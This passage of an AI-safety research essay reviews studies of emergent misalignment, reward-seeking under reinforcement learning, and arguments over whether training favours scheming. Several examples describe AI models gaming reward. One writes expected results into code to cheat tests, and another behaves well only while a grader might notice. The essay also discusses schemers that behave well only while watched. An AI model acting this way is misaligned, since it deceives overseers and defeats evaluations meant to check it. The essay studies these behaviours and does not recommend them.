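The lower loss isn't surprising by itself, since an extra penalty normally makes a model fit its main data less well. The return to the general solution is stronger evidence, because both models were by then being trained on the same loss. By this measure the general solution is simpler, in the sense that gradient descent favours small weights. However, it changed the model's behaviour more, with answers that differed from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did.

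In the discussion of the results, Turner and others suggest that the narrow rule is at a disadvantage because it requires the model to decide whether a question is medical. Cross-entropy loss heavily penalizes occasional confident mistakes. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer in the data a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. A narrow model gives it 0.95 on 97% of the medical questions, but mistakes the other 3% for non-medical ones and gives it 0.01. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.92, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.27 bits. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it is odd that a language model would have trouble recognizing medical questions. One participant answers that many cases are borderline, such as a pain in the jaw, so even a well-calibrated model would be uncertain about them.

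If the hypothesis is right, ignoring the subject of a question helps a model fit the medical data better but also causes the harm on all other subjects. Take-the-best also benefits from ignoring cues, but a forecaster who uses it doesn't apply a rule learned on German cities to every other question.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different course of training could avoid the broad solution. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they asked more questions. Across models and data sets, a lower training loss mostly went with more misalignment. Early stopping worked with noisy digits because the network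 learned the signal before the noise. Here the model learned the narrow task and the broad misalignment together, so stopping early could not separate them. The search varied only the schedule, for one model on one data set, so it doesn't rule out better solutions elsewhere.

### How broad the misalignment is

Emergent misalignment generalises to some prompts more than others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran 822 prompts through the original models and measured how close each prompt's activations were to the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the prompts furthest from the data got the least evil answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. It was −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning, so the prompts themselves don't explain the pattern. The −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance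 predicts evil answers, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer that worked best, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

We would expect something like this from the neural tangent kernel. For a single linear layer, the kernel between two inputs is the inner product of their activations entering the layer. Correcting the output for one prompt therefore changes the outputs most for prompts with similar activations.

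Li and colleagues also changed the format of the data while keeping the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They did not find a single direction for misalignment inside the models. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated), but the directions learned from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

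*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an even more superficial influence. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the effect came largely from a difference in response length, which acted as a shortcut. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, repeated training could push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

Earlier training also matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments on an artificial task. Researchers varied how much of the unwanted behaviour was in a network's pretraining data, trained the network to behave well, then taught it the unwanted behaviour again on one task. For a hard task, the ratio of the effect on other tasks to the effect on the trained one rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of unwanted behaviour in pretraining increased. For an easy task, the ratio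 barely changed. What counts as a simple change therefore depends partly on what the network has already learned, much as Marty and colleagues expected pretraining to make some features easier to learn than others.

These results suggest that it is too strong to say fine-tuning switches on an evil character. They are compatible with Soligo and Turner's measurements, which show that a broad solution beat one particular narrow one on medical data. That finding can hold even if the broad solution doesn't affect the model's response to every prompt.

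### Reinforcement learning in many environments

Modern models also go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they attempt tasks and the outputs that earn high reward become more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model on which van der Weij gave feedback, offers a hypothesis about one such pressure, that more varied training makes a model more likely to become reward-seeking, meaning it reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly.

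A simple count shows why that could happen. If training consists of 10,000 updates spread evenly across ten environments, a habit that helps in only one of them gets 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it gets ten. A strategy that helps everywhere gets 10,000 in both cases, provided that what the model learns in one environment transfers to the others.

The toy model sorts attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't, and both kinds improve with practice. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking takes over if it gives an advantage on average at the start and transfers at least as well as local skills. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs, roughly according to a power law. The model assumes that practising a task without reasoning about reward never improves the attempts that do reason about it, which its author calls unrealistic.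 One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on local skill in every environment, in which case learning it would bring little benefit. Another pointed out that arithmetic also works across environments, so varied training could just as well favour harmless general skills.

The underlying bookkeeping comes from evolutionary biology. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into a selection term and a transmission term. Selection gives

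change in average = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

if outputs multiply in proportion to their reward. Suppose 10% of answers reason about the grader and are right 80% of the time, while the rest are right 60% of the time. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average reward is 0.62, so the share of answers that reason about the grader rises by 2.9 percentage points in one round.

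*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the Price equation to features inside a language model during 20 steps of RL on school mathematics. The experimenters held each answer's feature score fixed, so the measured change came only from selection. The sign of a feature's initial correlation with reward matched the direction of its change, but the size and course of the change varied between features. The Price equation holds by definition when every term is measured, so the match with the initial correlation is the more interesting result. That result covers only a short run and does not yet extend to goals.

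Two studies have tested for reward-seeking directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of a model from different stages of RL. They used invented documents to teach each version what its grader favoured and what another authority, such as its users or the law, favoured. According to Apollo Research, the results indicate that RL can increase reward-seeking as training goes on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Because the replication used a different model, it can't show whether the difference is due to the amount of RL, its variety or something else.

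Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of why such a test has to examine more than behaviour. A model could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected test results into its code, but decides not to because a grader might notice. The model behaves as intended, but for the wrong reason. Such reward-seeking is still not scheming. Carlsmith separates models that want reward on the current task from schemers, which want it as a means to something later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seekers in a wider family of simple motivations that do well under training, and calls it far from certain that any will arise.

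### From features to goals

Belrose and Pope use spectral bias as evidence against scheming. They argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change slowly with their inputs, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching.

But whether a function varies slowly or quickly depends on how one measures distance between its inputs, as Rahaman and colleagues showed with flower-shaped curves. Two prompts that differ by only a few words may produce very different activations if the model has learned to tell a test from real use. A change in behaviour that is abrupt relative to the text would then be gradual relative to the activations. Li and colleagues made the right kind of measurement to settle this, but they measured distance from bad advice, not from signs of being watched. Until someone measures the latter, the step from spectral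 bias to conclusions about treacherous behaviour is an assumption.

Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming needs. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024 because models write out long chains of reasoning and read them back, so a single pass through the network no longer limits the number of steps.

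The results on linear features also apply here to some extent. A single steering vector was enough to make a model broadly misaligned, much as a single linear feature was enough for Shah and colleagues' networks. However, a steering vector could also produce the narrow solution, only less efficiently. The preference was therefore for a smaller and more robust change, given what the model had already learned in pretraining, rather than for fewer directions.

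Taken at face value, the medical experiment is evidence that simplicity doesn't favour scheming. The model learned "give bad advice" rather than "give bad advice if the question is medical" because the second rule has an extra condition. A schemer's behaviour also has a condition, since it behaves well only while that serves its purpose, so the same reasoning favours the shorter rule "behave well". Hubinger could answer that a schemer doesn't store this condition, but stores a goal and works out from it when to behave well.

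The two sides therefore disagree about whether networks store goals at all. Hubinger's sum treats the goal as a separate term, while Belrose and Pope regard a goal as a description of many learned habits. They imagine a hospital planner that generates surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that searching harder would lead it to plans that fool its risk estimate, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than to plots against patients' lawyers. If they are right, the length of a goal's description has little to do with what training finds, and the relevant comparison is between habits, where the unconditional one has the advantage. Soligo and Turner compared two habits, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on a model known to contain a separate goal.
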